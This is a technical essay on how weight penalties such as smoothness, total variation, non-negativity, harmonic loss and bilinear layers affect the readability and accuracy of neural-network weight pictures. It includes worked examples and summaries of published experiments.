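On a line of pixels, this prior describes a random walk. Each weight equals the previous one plus a normally distributed step with variance σ²/λ, so a larger λ means smaller expected steps. The prior doesn't constrain the overall level, since adding the same number to every weight leaves the differences unchanged. The value of 1 in the middle of the bar is thus a sensible guess if you believe the prior, just as 0 is if you believe the assumption behind weight decay, but neither value came from the images.

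### Coarse and fine patterns

Any picture of weights is a sum of simple patterns, some broad and some fine, and the smoothness penalty acts on each of them separately. These are the patterns that Δ only rescales, so that Δp = μp for some number μ, called the eigenvalue. To avoid complications at the ends, we can join a row of pixels into a ring. If all the weights are equal, every difference is zero and μ = 0. If they alternate between 1 and −1, each weight differs by 2 from both neighbours, and μ = 4, the largest value possible on a ring. The patterns in between are waves, and μ grows as their wavelength gets shorter. On a two-dimensional grid, the finest pattern is a checkerboard, with μ close to 8.

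Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled so that the data loss rises by exactly the squared distance from the unpenalised weights. If a pattern has strength c₀ in the unpenalised weights, its new strength c minimises:

(c − c₀)² + λμc²

Setting the slope to zero gives c = c₀ / (1 + λμ). With λ = 1, the constant pattern keeps its strength and the alternating pattern shrinks to a fifth of its original strength.

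The Stanford notes also point to a more general family of penalties that replaces μ by any non-negative function of it. If the function is always 1, the result is weight decay, which shrinks every pattern equally. Squaring μ gives a penalty that is gentler on broad waves and harsher on fine ones. For a ring of eight pixels and λ = 1, the patterns keep these fractions of their strength:

| Waves around the ring | μ | Weight decay | Smoothness penalty | Penalty with μ² |
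|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all weights equal) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 4 (alternating) | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Weight decay makes this picture fainter without changing its shape. Software usually rescales the colours to the largest weight, so the difference would not be visible.

With correlated inputs, the result also depends on how much the training images vary along a pattern. If s is the variance of the inputs along the pattern, and the data loss is an average over images, the penalty leaves a fraction s / (s + λμ) of that pattern in the weights. This is exact when the correlations divide the inputs into the same patterns as the grid does. For the two pixels with a correlation of 0.98, the difference pattern has s = 0.02 and μ = 2, so a penalty with λ = 0.1 leaves 9% of it.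 If the pixels were uncorrelated, the same penalty would leave 83%. In ordinary images the fine patterns have low variance, so the penalty acts most strongly where the unpenalised weights are least reliable. By the same formula, weight decay also shrinks low-variance patterns more than high-variance ones, so it removes some of the speckle on real images.

Training with the penalty generally gives different weights from blurring the finished picture, although the two coincide for uncorrelated inputs. Blurring the stripes (1, 0, 1, 0) by the formula (I + Δ)⁻¹w, where I is the identity matrix, gives about (0.71, 0.43, 0.57, 0.29). For inputs of the form (a, a, b, b), this changes the output from a + b to about 1.14a + 0.86b. Training with the penalty produces the grey bar, which is smoother than the blurred stripes and still outputs a + b for all these inputs. Training can keep the output correct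 because the other weights can adjust to make up for a change in one of them, which blurring does not allow.

Whether the penalty improves accuracy depends on the ideal weights. Shrinking a pattern reduces both the noise in it and any real part of it. On the ring with λ = 1, the alternating pattern loses four fifths of its strength. Its expected squared error falls only if the variance of its noise was more than two thirds of the square of its true strength. Krogh and Hertz's formula for the best weight decay applies here with λμ in place of λ, so a single λ is ideal for all patterns when their squared true strengths fall off as 1/μ. The random-walk prior assumes this falloff, and a task that depends on broad shapes comes close to it. If the task depends on thin lines or fine texture, the penalty removes useful weights along with the noise, and may make the network less accurate even if the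 picture looks better.

### Penalised discriminants for handwritten digits

By the mid-1990s, statisticians were smoothing pictures of weights in this way for Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler classifier than a neural network. It finds weighted sums of the inputs, called discriminants, that put the classes far apart compared with the spread within each class. It then assigns a new image to the class whose average discriminant values are nearest to the image's own. Ten digit classes give at most nine discriminants. Each has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as an image.

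The method runs into the difficulties described above when there are many correlated inputs. In *Penalized Discriminant Analysis*, Hastie, Buja and Tibshirani (1995) considered inputs such as the pixels of an image or the successive points of a sampled curve. They thought it natural, and sometimes essential, to make the weights for such inputs vary smoothly, both to improve predictions and to make the weights easier to interpret. They tried the method on speech and handwritten characters.

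The handwritten digits were greyscale images of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 256 weights per picture. As the Stanford notes explain, the method first solves a separate regression for each digit. Let X be the table of training images, one per row, and let Y be a column with a 1 for every image of the digit in question and a 0 for every other image. The weights β minimise the squared errors plus λβᵀΔβ. Setting the gradient to zero gives:

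β = (XᵀX + λΔ)⁻¹XᵀY

A further calculation combines the ten sets of weights into the discriminants. Each discriminant is a weighted sum of smooth pictures, so it is smooth too.

The formula also removes any dependence on a random start. Without the penalty, many solutions fit equally well if some pixel is always black or always equal to another, because XᵀX then has no inverse. The penalty is zero only when all weights are equal, and adding the same amount to every weight changes the predictions because the digits contain different amounts of ink. So there is exactly one solution, and anyone who uses the same images and the same λ will get the same picture.

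Hastie and colleagues set the amount of smoothing through the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a model can fit its data. The fitted values are Ŷ = SY, where S is a matrix that depends on the images and λ, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of the diagonal entries of S. An unpenalised regression with 256 independent pixels has 256 degrees of freedom. According to the Stanford notes, the digit classifier used about 40 for each digit. It still has 256 weights, hardly any of them zero, but together they can fit the data only about as flexibly as 40 unrestricted weights.

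If the pixels were uncorrelated, the degrees of freedom would be the sum of the surviving fractions 1/(1 + λμ) over all 256 patterns, which is about 40 when λ is roughly 2.4. At that λ, the broadest wave across the image would keep about 92% of its strength and the finest checkerboard about 5%. Real pixels are correlated, so the actual percentages differ, but these indicate roughly how strong the smoothing was. The coefficient images lose their pixel-by-pixel speckle and show broad light and dark regions, which a person can compare with the shapes of the digits.

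These regions are easier to describe than speckle, but the penalty would produce some of their smoothness whatever the digits looked like. At 40 degrees of freedom, a real thin dark line between two light regions could disappear. To check for lost detail, one can increase the degrees of freedom and see whether the new detail improves classification of images left out of training. The result for this one-layer classifier may not hold for networks with hidden layers, where later weights can compensate for changes in the first layer.

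### Total variation and sharp edges

The smoothness penalty makes sharp edges expensive because it squares the differences. A single jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, but ten steps of 0.1 cost only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so training replaces the jump with a slope. Total variation, a penalty on the sum of absolute differences, avoids this:

penalty = Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ|, summed over pairs of neighbours

The penalty is now 1 for both the jump and the ten small steps, so it doesn't favour blurring an edge that the data support. Total variation is the L1 penalty applied to the differences between neighbouring weights instead of the weights themselves. Just as L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, total variation makes many neighbours exactly equal, which produces flat patches with abrupt borders.

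Take a line of ten uncorrelated pixels whose unpenalised weights are five zeros followed by five ones. With λ = 1, the smoothness penalty turns them into:

0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.28, 0.72, 0.89, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99

Total variation with the same λ gives five weights of 0.1 and five of 0.9. The contrast is lower, but the edge is as sharp as before and in the same place. Total variation can also distort the picture, typically by turning a noisy, gradual slope into a staircase. A soft blob and a crisp patch may therefore come from similar underlying weights under different penalties.

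Discriminant analysis also has a version with this penalty. *Penalized classification using Fisher's linear discriminant* (Witten and Tibshirani, 2011) addresses data with more features than examples, where the ordinary method breaks down and its results are hard to interpret. Their software, described in RDocumentation's *penalizedLDA* (2015), offers either a plain L1 penalty or the fused lasso. The fused lasso adds total variation to L1, so it favours pictures that are zero in most places and flat in the rest.

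Total variation does not solve the problem of the pixel that is always black. When both neighbours are held at 1, it sets the middle weight to 1, as the smoothness penalty does. When one neighbour is 0 and the other is 1, every value between them gives the same penalty, so the weight again depends on its random start. When both neighbours are 1, the fused lasso sets the middle weight to 0 if its L1 part is more than twice as strong as its total-variation part, and to 1 if it is less. The picture then shows a gap or an unbroken bar depending only on the ratio of two settings that the researcher chose.

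## Smoothness penalties in neural networks and their effect on accuracy

The penalised digit classifier of Hastie and colleagues had no hidden layers. Around the same time, other researchers added smoothness penalties to neural networks, usually to improve accuracy rather than to get clearer pictures of the weights. The penalties generally made the weights smoother, but their effect on accuracy ranged from a large gain to a small loss.

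### Speech and characters

An early smoothness penalty made pictures of a network's weights much cleaner but did not improve accuracy. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Prior Knowledge in E-set Recognition*, Lang and Hinton trained networks to tell apart the spoken letter names "B", "D", "E" and "V". A hundred men said each name twice, once for training and once for testing. The input was a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that gives a sound's energy at each frequency and moment, here with 16 frequency bands and 12 time steps. The simplest networks had no hidden layer, so the weights of each output unit form a picture on the same grid. Without a penalty, people who could read spectrograms could find sensible detectors in these pictures, along with many details that made no sense to them. Lang and Hinton attributed these details to the small, noisy training set and added a smoothness penalty.

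The stray details disappeared, and sharp changes remained mainly at the release of the consonant, the moment that distinguishes the four names. But accuracy on complete test recordings fell from 37% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. That is a difference of about 8 recordings out of 400, too few to prove that smoothing did harm, but it didn't help. Lang and Hinton attribute this to the useful cue lasting only about 50 milliseconds. A smoothness penalty makes a network treat neighbouring irrelevant inputs alike, when it should ignore them.

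Ordinary weight decay also failed, producing only a fainter copy of the original picture. A modified version worked better. Its penalty on each weight is proportional to w²/(2.5 + w²), which is 0.29 for a weight of 1, 0.91 for a weight of 5 and 0.98 for a weight of 10. The penalty therefore barely increases as a large weight grows, but it still pushes small weights towards zero. This network got 48% of the recordings right, and its detectors stood out clearly from a faint background. The picture and the accuracy improved together because this penalty suited a task with a few brief cues. Lang and Hinton relied on experts' readings of the pictures and did not test whether those readings were correct.

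Jean and Wang (1994), in *Weight smoothing to improve network generalization*, had more success with smoothing. They tried it on waveforms, printed characters in several fonts and handwritten numerals, and found that the networks had smooth weights and did better on new examples. This doesn't show that the weights were readable, because a reader can look at a smooth picture of a unit's weights and still be unable to say what the unit responds to.

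*A Performance Evaluation of Variations to the Standard Back-propagation Algorithm* (Bebis, 1995) compared weight smoothing, weight decay, and cross-validation, which checks a network on examples held out of training. On two real-world databases, using all three together worked significantly better than using any one alone.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain such mixed results by splitting a model's expected error into bias and variance. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of data. Bias is the error that would remain if we averaged the predictions of models trained on many different samples. A penalty usually reduces variance and increases bias, so it helps only when the drop in variance is larger than the rise in bias.

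Take a single pattern in the weights, such as a fine ripple, whose ideal strength is 1. Suppose that random errors in n training examples give the estimated strength a variance of 10/n, and that a smoothness penalty halves whatever strength the data suggest. The ripple is then too weak by ½ on average, which adds ¼ to the expected squared error, but the variance falls to a quarter of its former value:

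expected squared error = 0.25 + 2.5/n

| Training examples | Error without the penalty | Error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The penalty helps with fewer than 30 examples and hurts with more. If the ideal weights contain no ripple, the penalty can only remove noise, so it helps with any number of examples. Lang and Hinton's task had few examples, which favours smoothing, but it also depended on fine detail, which makes smoothing less suitable.

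The penalty hurts accuracy in the lower rows because it is the same for every amount of data. The ideal shrinkage here would keep half of the ripple with 10 examples and 99% with 1,000. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues applied the same principle to handwritten digits by tuning the capacity of linear classifiers (roughly, how many different patterns they can fit) to the amount of training data.

### Image classifiers with many examples and with few

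If this account is right, smoothing should do little for a network with tens of thousands of training images. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* gives results for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, which both have that many. Its penalty compares each weight with its eight neighbours on the grid:

penalty = Σ (8 × the weight − the sum of its eight neighbours)²

Like the μ² penalty of the previous section, this one penalizes fine shapes more heavily than broad ones. Neighbours beyond the edge of the image count as zero, so the penalty also pulls weights at the border towards zero. A faded margin in a picture of the weights may come from this effect rather than from the images. A variant of the penalty sums absolute values instead of squares.

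The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. For networks tested with two settings, it gives the better result. All the networks also used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Squared smoothness penalty | Absolute smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.61 | 98.75 | 98.81 (with weight decay) | 98.39 |
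| MNIST, convolutional | 99.21 | 99.16 | 99.27 | 99.29 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 80.49 | not reported | 82.09 (with weight decay) | 82.18 (with weight decay) |

On MNIST the differences in accuracy are tiny. The fully connected network was 0.06 percentage points more accurate with the smoothness penalty than with weight decay, a difference of 6 of the 10,000 test images, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The gain on CIFAR-10 is bigger, but every network with a smoothness penalty also had weight decay, and none had weight decay alone, so weight decay may account for some or all of the gain. In the convolutional networks, the penalty applies to a fully connected layer after the last convolution, so the smoothed weights don't form pictures that can be compared with the input pixels. The paper reports roughness scores for a few example images, from 135.7 for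 the roughest to 0.07 for the smoothest, but doesn't measure whether people can read the learned weights.

Smoothing did far more in an experiment with only a few images per class. Feinman and Lake (2019), in *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks*, did not decide in advance how smooth a filter should be. They learned it from earlier networks, with this penalty:

penalty = wᵀΣ⁻¹w

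Here w lists the weights of a filter, and Σ is a table of how strongly each pair of weights varied together in the earlier filters. If the weights were unrelated and equally variable, the penalty would be ordinary weight decay. If a filter instead has two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.05 for the weights (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), whereas weight decay gives 2 for both pairs. With a correlation of −0.9, the two penalties would swap, and weights of opposite sign would have the lower one. So the method produces smooth filters only because the earlier filters were smooth.

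Feinman and Lake trained a small convolutional network 20 times on silhouettes of 20 kinds of object and computed a separate Σ for each layer. They then trained a fresh network on ten new kinds, with three images of each. Averaged over ten runs, it classified 53.0% of the test images correctly with weight decay and 82.1% with the learned penalty. To test the benefit on photographs, they repeated the silhouette stage with coloured backgrounds and used the resulting penalty to train a network on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, with ten photographs per class. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 77.6%.

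These gains are large, though the test sets had only 60 silhouettes and 200 photographs. The learned penalty also drew on the earlier silhouettes, which the network with weight decay never saw. Feinman and Lake did not include a third network with a fixed smoothness penalty, which would have shown how much of the gain came from smoothness alone. They did hope to develop a general smoothness penalty that needs no earlier training.

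They showed pictures of the filters but did not measure how readable they were. One of their figures places trained first-layer filters beside random samples from the fitted distribution, and the two look alike. No task shaped the individual samples, so anything a person recognises in them comes from the general statistics of filters. A trained filter may likewise look structured because of the penalty.

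Smoothness is easier to measure than readability. *Hyper-Convolution Networks for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2021) uses one network to generate the filters of another and measures the filters' roughness by their average Laplacian. It finds that deeper filters are less smooth than those in the first layer. A filter whose weights are all equal is perfectly smooth by this measure, but in the first layer it would detect only overall brightness.

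### Smoothing from one filter to the next

More recent work uses smoothness to make networks smaller. Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues (2025), in *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning*, penalised differences between successive filters in a layer, not between neighbouring positions within a filter. Their simplest penalty adds up absolute differences, as total variation does. The filters in a layer have no natural order, so the penalty creates one by making filters with adjacent numbers similar. (*Beyond topography* (2025) applies a related penalty to units laid out on an 11 × 11 grid.)

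The purpose is pruning, or removing weights from a network after training. Runkel and colleagues write each filter as one row of a table and approximate the table as the product of two smaller tables. A layer of 512 filters with 4,608 weights each has about 2.36 million weights. If every filter is a mixture of the same 100 typical rows, two tables with 512,000 weights in total can replace the original table. The approximation works better when many filters resemble one another.

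An unpenalised ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, reached 94.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the simplest penalty, accuracy peaked at 94.51% with a penalty strength of λ = 0.05 and fell to 91.89% at λ = 15, the strongest setting. But the network trained at λ = 15 was the best one to compress. It still reached up to 91% with 70% fewer weights, and 85% with 80% fewer.

The paper includes drawings of one layer's weights at three values of λ, and the weights become visibly smoother as λ rises. The drawings show that the filters are easy to compress, but they don't show whether anyone can tell what the filters detect.

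### Models of neurons in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists often have a reason to want smooth weights for their own sake. They train networks to predict how strongly a neuron responds to an image, then inspect the weights to find the neuron's receptive field, the part of the image it responds to.

*Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"* (Klindt, Ecker and colleagues, 2017) models neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. Klindt and colleagues penalised the Laplacian of the convolutional filters because they had little data, with 55 to 103 neurons per scan and at most 1,800 training images. The network's predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.50 on average, compared with 0.47 for the best earlier model. The two models differ in several ways, and Klindt and colleagues did not report a version without the smoothness penalty, so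 we don't know how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, did run that comparison, on 166 neurons from two monkeys. They passed the images through part of the trained classifier VGG-19 and learned 25,600 weights from its channels to each neuron. They applied a smoothness penalty, an L1 penalty and a third penalty that confines each neuron to a few channels. They scored predictions by the percentage they explained of the variation in responses that was due to the images:

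| Penalties on the weights to each neuron | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| All three | 52% |
| No smoothness penalty | 51% |
| No L1 penalty | 49% |
| None | 33% |

Dropping the smoothness penalty hardly affected the predictions, but it changed how the weights looked a lot. Cadena and colleagues show five neurons whose weights, with all three penalties, form compact, smooth patches that look like receptive fields. Without the smoothness penalty the weights are rougher and less localised, and without any penalty they look like noise. The researchers left the smoothness penalty out of another of their models because it mainly improved interpretability.

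The compact patches are plausible because neurons in this part of the brain respond to small regions of an image. But the predictions give almost no reason to prefer them to the scattered weights. Separate measurements of the receptive fields, such as those made by flashing dots at different places on a screen, would be better evidence. The paper doesn't compare the five neurons' weights with such measurements, so it provides examples of readable weights but no measure of readability.

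Klindt and colleagues simulated neurons using a filter they had chosen, so they could compare learned filters with the true one. A network fitted to 1,000 such neurons with 256 samples learned a much cleaner filter than linear regression with weight decay did from 4,096. The regression still predicted better, explaining 65% of the variation against the network's 55%. The network had difficulty finding each neuron's position, which the picture of the filter does not show. Neither model had a smoothness penalty, so the clean filter came from pooling many neurons.

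A shortage of data is also a weaker reason for smoothing than it was in 2017. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, the mice saw between 32,440 and 52,868 images.

### Choosing the penalty strength

The training loss can't be used to choose λ, because it is normally lowest with no penalty. Researchers therefore set aside some labelled examples as a validation set, train a network at each of several values of λ, and keep the value whose network predicts the validation examples best. They then measure accuracy on a third set of examples, because the score used to choose λ overestimates accuracy. Cadena and colleagues tried four widely spaced values for each of their three penalties, separately for every neuron. Feinman and Lake searched for the best λ for weight decay as well as for their own penalty, which makes the comparison fairer. But their validation set for silhouettes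 had only 30 images, so a single image changed the validation accuracy by more than three percentage points.

The ResNet-18 results show how chance can affect the choice of penalty strength. Accuracy peaks at 94.51% at λ = 0.05, compared with 94.04% at λ = 0.01 and 94.03% at λ = 0.1. This isolated peak is probably due largely to luck, especially as Runkel and colleagues compared 13 penalty strengths on the test images. The decline at high λ is more trustworthy because accuracy falls at every step from λ = 1 to λ = 15.

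The λ that predicts best may not give the most readable picture, because quite different weights can make almost the same predictions. If the ideal weights for the two pixels from earlier, with a correlation of 0.98, are (1, 1), then the weights (1.5, 0.5) make one pixel look three times as important as the other. The resulting error has only about 0.25% of the variance of the correct output, which is too small to detect with most validation sets. The validation scores may therefore be practically equal over a wide range of λ, even though the pictures differ.

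More data can also make accuracy and readability conflict. As the number of examples grows, the best λ for prediction usually falls, and real fine detail returns to the weights. A larger λ would give a smoother picture that might be easier to describe, but it would leave out details that the more accurate network uses. Raising λ improves readability only up to a point, because every weight eventually takes the same value and the picture is blank.

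A common compromise is to take the largest λ whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. This favours smoother weights when the differences in error are too small to be reliable, but it doesn't measure readability. To measure that, a researcher could show people a unit's weights, ask which of two new images will activate the unit more, and compare their answers with its real activations.

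### Smooth weights and smooth functions

Researchers also call the function that a network computes "smooth" if a small change to the input causes only a small, gradual change in the output. This is different from having smooth weights. A linear unit whose weights alternate between 0.01 and −0.01 has weights that look rough as a picture, but a small change to the input barely changes its output. If all its weights are 1,000, the picture is smooth and the smoothness penalty is zero, but a slight change in the input's brightness causes a huge change in the output.

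Penalties on the function a network computes act on its derivatives, which measure how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a linear unit the derivatives are the weights, so a penalty on their squares is weight decay and does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* shows that adding random noise to the training inputs also encourages the output to be a smooth function of the input. With squared error and a linear unit, independent noise of variance s² on every input adds exactly s² Σ wᵢ² to the expected loss. More recently, *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (Janvier, 2026) penalises derivatives to keep long simulations stable. Even if this works, the weights may be no easier to read.

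Smooth weights do have a consequence for the derivatives, though. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the output with respect to input i is:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σₕ vₕ f′(zₕ) wₕᵢ

Here wₕᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit h, zₕ is that unit's total before the activation function f, and vₕ is its weight to the output. Drawn on the input grid, these derivatives form a weighted sum of the first-layer pictures. When every first-layer picture is smooth, the derivatives also tend to change gradually from one input to the next, though they may still be large.

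Aires, Schmitt and colleagues (1999), in *The "weight smoothing" regularization of MLP for Jacobian stabilization*, smoothed a network's weights to stabilize its derivatives. The network approximated how radiation passes through the atmosphere, and they needed its derivatives as well as its outputs to infer the state of the atmosphere from radiation. A low output error did not guarantee good derivatives, because too small a contribution from one input could be offset by too large a contribution from its neighbour. Smoothing the weights made the derivatives more regular and improved them for this inference. Aires and colleagues had a physical reason to expect smooth derivatives, which a researcher who smooths weights only to make them easier to read may not have.

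## Constraints that make weights resemble parts, prototypes or known patterns

A smoothness penalty makes neighbouring weights similar, regardless of what they depict. Other constraints push each set of weights towards something a person could name, such as a stroke of a digit, a typical "3" or a DNA sequence that a protein binds to. In a few cases, researchers know in advance what the weights should show, so they can check whether a readable picture is also faithful.

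### Weights that can only add

The simplest of these constraints forbids negative weights. It comes from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which Lee and Seung popularised in 1999. NMF can rebuild every image in a collection as a sum of shared patterns, and these patterns tend to be parts of objects. *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (Vogel, 2023) repeats the usual explanation that patterns can be added but never subtracted.

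Suppose the images are 3s and 8s. If subtraction is allowed, a 3 can be an 8 minus its left-hand strokes. Without subtraction, a pattern with ink on the left can't be used to build a 3, because no other pattern can remove that ink. A pattern used in both digits can therefore contain only the ink they share, which is the right-hand curves.

Non-negativity doesn't guarantee parts, though. A non-negative factorization can reproduce the two-pixel images (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly by adding multiples of the single pixels (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are parts, but it can also reproduce them exactly by using the two whole images as its components.

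In *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, Zurada (2014) attributes much of the opacity of neural networks to terms that cancel each other. In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) constrained weights to be non-negative in networks for MNIST digits and Reuters news texts, and compared the learned patterns with those of an ordinary network and of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They concluded that non-negative weights make a network's operation easier to interpret.

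The argument for parts is weaker in a classifier, because its weights are applied to an image instead of being used to rebuild it, so they don't have to stay within the inked area. But if no weight is negative and the activation functions never decrease, brightening a pixel can never lower any unit's activation. Routes through the network also can't cancel each other the way they did in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, so an expanded weight of zero means that there is no working route.

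A class score still can't be read alone. Let R be the ink in the right-hand curves and L the ink in the left-hand strokes, and suppose the scores are:

score for 3 = 1.2R

score for 8 = R + L

For a 3 (R = 1, L = 0), the scores for 3 and 8 are 1.2 and 1. For an 8 (R = 1, L = 1), they are 1.2 and 2. Ink on the left counts against a 3 only because it raises the score for 8, so someone who looked only at the picture of the weights for 3 would not see this effect.

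*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compares the accuracy of networks with and without a constraint that keeps weights from being negative. Its method stores an adjustable number for each weight and passes it through ReLU to get the weight that the network uses. Because contributions don't cancel, activations can grow out of control from layer to layer, so training starts from small weights and includes weight decay. Over ten runs, the median accuracy of a fully connected network was 98.30% with the constraint and 98.39% without it. For a convolutional network, the medians were 98.50% and 99.19%, so the constraint nearly doubled the error rate.

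A gentler alternative is to penalize negative weights. If the penalty is squared, it tends to leave some weights slightly negative. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) adds an L1 term to push these up to zero. (An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input.) Most weights end up non-negative, with little or no loss of classification accuracy.

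Vogel replaced the usual layers of a network with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). The network's accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. Training is slower and uses more memory, because the network has to compute its hidden activations by repeated approximation.

### Harmonic loss and typical digits

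Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, make weights resemble whole examples by changing how a network scores its classes. In an ordinary classifier, the score yᵢ of class i is the weighted sum wᵢ · x, where x is the input to the last layer. The network converts the scores into probabilities and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability:

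pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Harmonic loss replaces the weighted sum with the distance between the input and the class's weight vector:

dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The exponent n sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. For example, if n = 2 and there are only two classes, at distances 1 and 2, their probabilities are in the ratio 1 to ¼, or 80% and 20%.

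Under cross-entropy, a class's probability reaches 1 only if its score becomes infinitely larger than the others, so the weights can keep growing. Under harmonic loss, it reaches 1 when the class's weight vector equals the input, because the distance between them is then zero. A class contains many different images, and its weight vector can't equal them all, so it ends up somewhere among them, at a point Baek and colleagues call the class centre.

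A single-layer network from 784 pixels to ten classes got 92.49% of MNIST test images right with harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy, a difference of one image in 10,000. The harmonic weights look like ten handwritten digits, and most weights near the border are almost exactly zero. The cross-entropy weights look much messier. Black border pixels have a value of zero, so training with cross-entropy doesn't change their weights, whereas harmonic loss pulls those weights towards zero.

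The pictures differ from average digits, however. A harmonic layer selects the nearest weight vector, so if its weights were the ten average images, it would be the method without training that reached 82.0% in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. The extra ten percentage points must come from the differences between the learned weights and the averages. Differentiating the loss shows that each training image pulls its own class's weights towards itself and pushes the other classes' weights away. Both effects are weaker when the network already gives the right answer a high probability. Images that are hard to classify therefore have a large influence on the final picture, though a viewer is likely to notice only that it looks like a 3.

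The two networks also have more in common than their pictures suggest. The squared distance expands to:

dᵢ² = ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ · x + ‖wᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the largest value of wᵢ · x − ½‖wᵢ‖². This is a weighted sum with a bias of −½‖wᵢ‖². An ordinary layer with those weights and biases would make exactly the same choices, which helps explain why the accuracies are almost equal.

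The choice between a 4 and a 9 therefore depends on the difference between their two pictures, w₄ − w₉, plus a constant. Strokes that appear equally in both pictures make each one easier to recognise but don't affect the choice. A picture of the difference would better show how the network separates the two digits, though it might not look like a digit. The digit pictures are readable as prototypes, and the network does compare images with them, but they don't highlight the pixels that decide a close case.

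Baek and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model, with harmonic loss. Its final loss was 3.146, against 3.159 for the standard version, but its maximum learning rate was ten times higher, so the two runs differed in more than the loss function. As evidence that the harmonic version is more interpretable, they plotted the vectors for words such as "jump", "jumped", "fasten" and "fastened" in two dimensions, and its points came closer to forming parallelograms than the standard version's did. This is a regularity in how the model stores words, and a reader can't tell from it what the model does with them.

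### Bilinear layers

Harmonic loss gives one picture per class, which is enough for a network with one layer. Hidden layers are harder because the activation function acts on each unit separately, and a product of weight matrices ignores it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that have no such function. Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer has two sets of weights, w and v, and multiplies the two weighted sums:

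hidden activation = (w · x)(v · x)

The multiplication still lets the network compute things that a linear layer can't, but in a form that is easy to expand. Every class score is now a sum over pairs of inputs, known as a quadratic form:

score = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The table Q follows exactly from the weights. For MNIST it would have 784 × 784 entries per digit, far too many to look at, so Pearce and colleagues break it down into eigenvectors, the patterns that Q only rescales. If vₖ is an eigenvector and λₖ its eigenvalue (here λ is not a penalty strength), then:

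score = Σₖ λₖ(vₖ · x)²

Each eigenvector can be drawn as an image with positive and negative regions. An input that matches only one region has a large squared dot product with the eigenvector, while matching both makes the square small because the two matches cancel. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the square raises or lowers the score.

A layer that multiplies two pixels, x₁x₂, is a simple example. Its score is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The decomposition is:

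x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The first eigenvector shows two equally bright pixels. When only one of them is on, the first eigenvector's term adds ¼ to the score and the second's subtracts ¼. Together the two eigenvectors describe the layer exactly, but someone who looked only at the first would think that one bright pixel is enough to raise the score.

In the digit network, few eigenvalues are large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but some respond to features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical patterns), so these pictures depend much less on the random starting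 weights than ordinary first-layer grids do. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Without regularisation, many of the pictures have strong spots at the edge of the image, where ink is rare. The best remedy Pearce and colleagues found was to add random noise to every pixel during training. The noise makes even a pixel that is nearly always black vary from image to image, so a large weight on it raises the loss.

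Pearce and colleagues increased the noise in four steps from zero and measured accuracies of 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. The eigenvectors looked more like digits at every step. A little noise also improved accuracy, but the highest noise level gave the most digit-like eigenvectors and the lowest accuracy. At that level, the noise was about three times as large as an average digit, measured by the square root of the sum of squared pixel values.

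*Weight-based Decomposition* reports a similar trade-off. Adding noise to every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34% and removed the spots at the edge of the pictures. Also adding weight decay made the pictures even cleaner, but lowered accuracy to what it had been without either.

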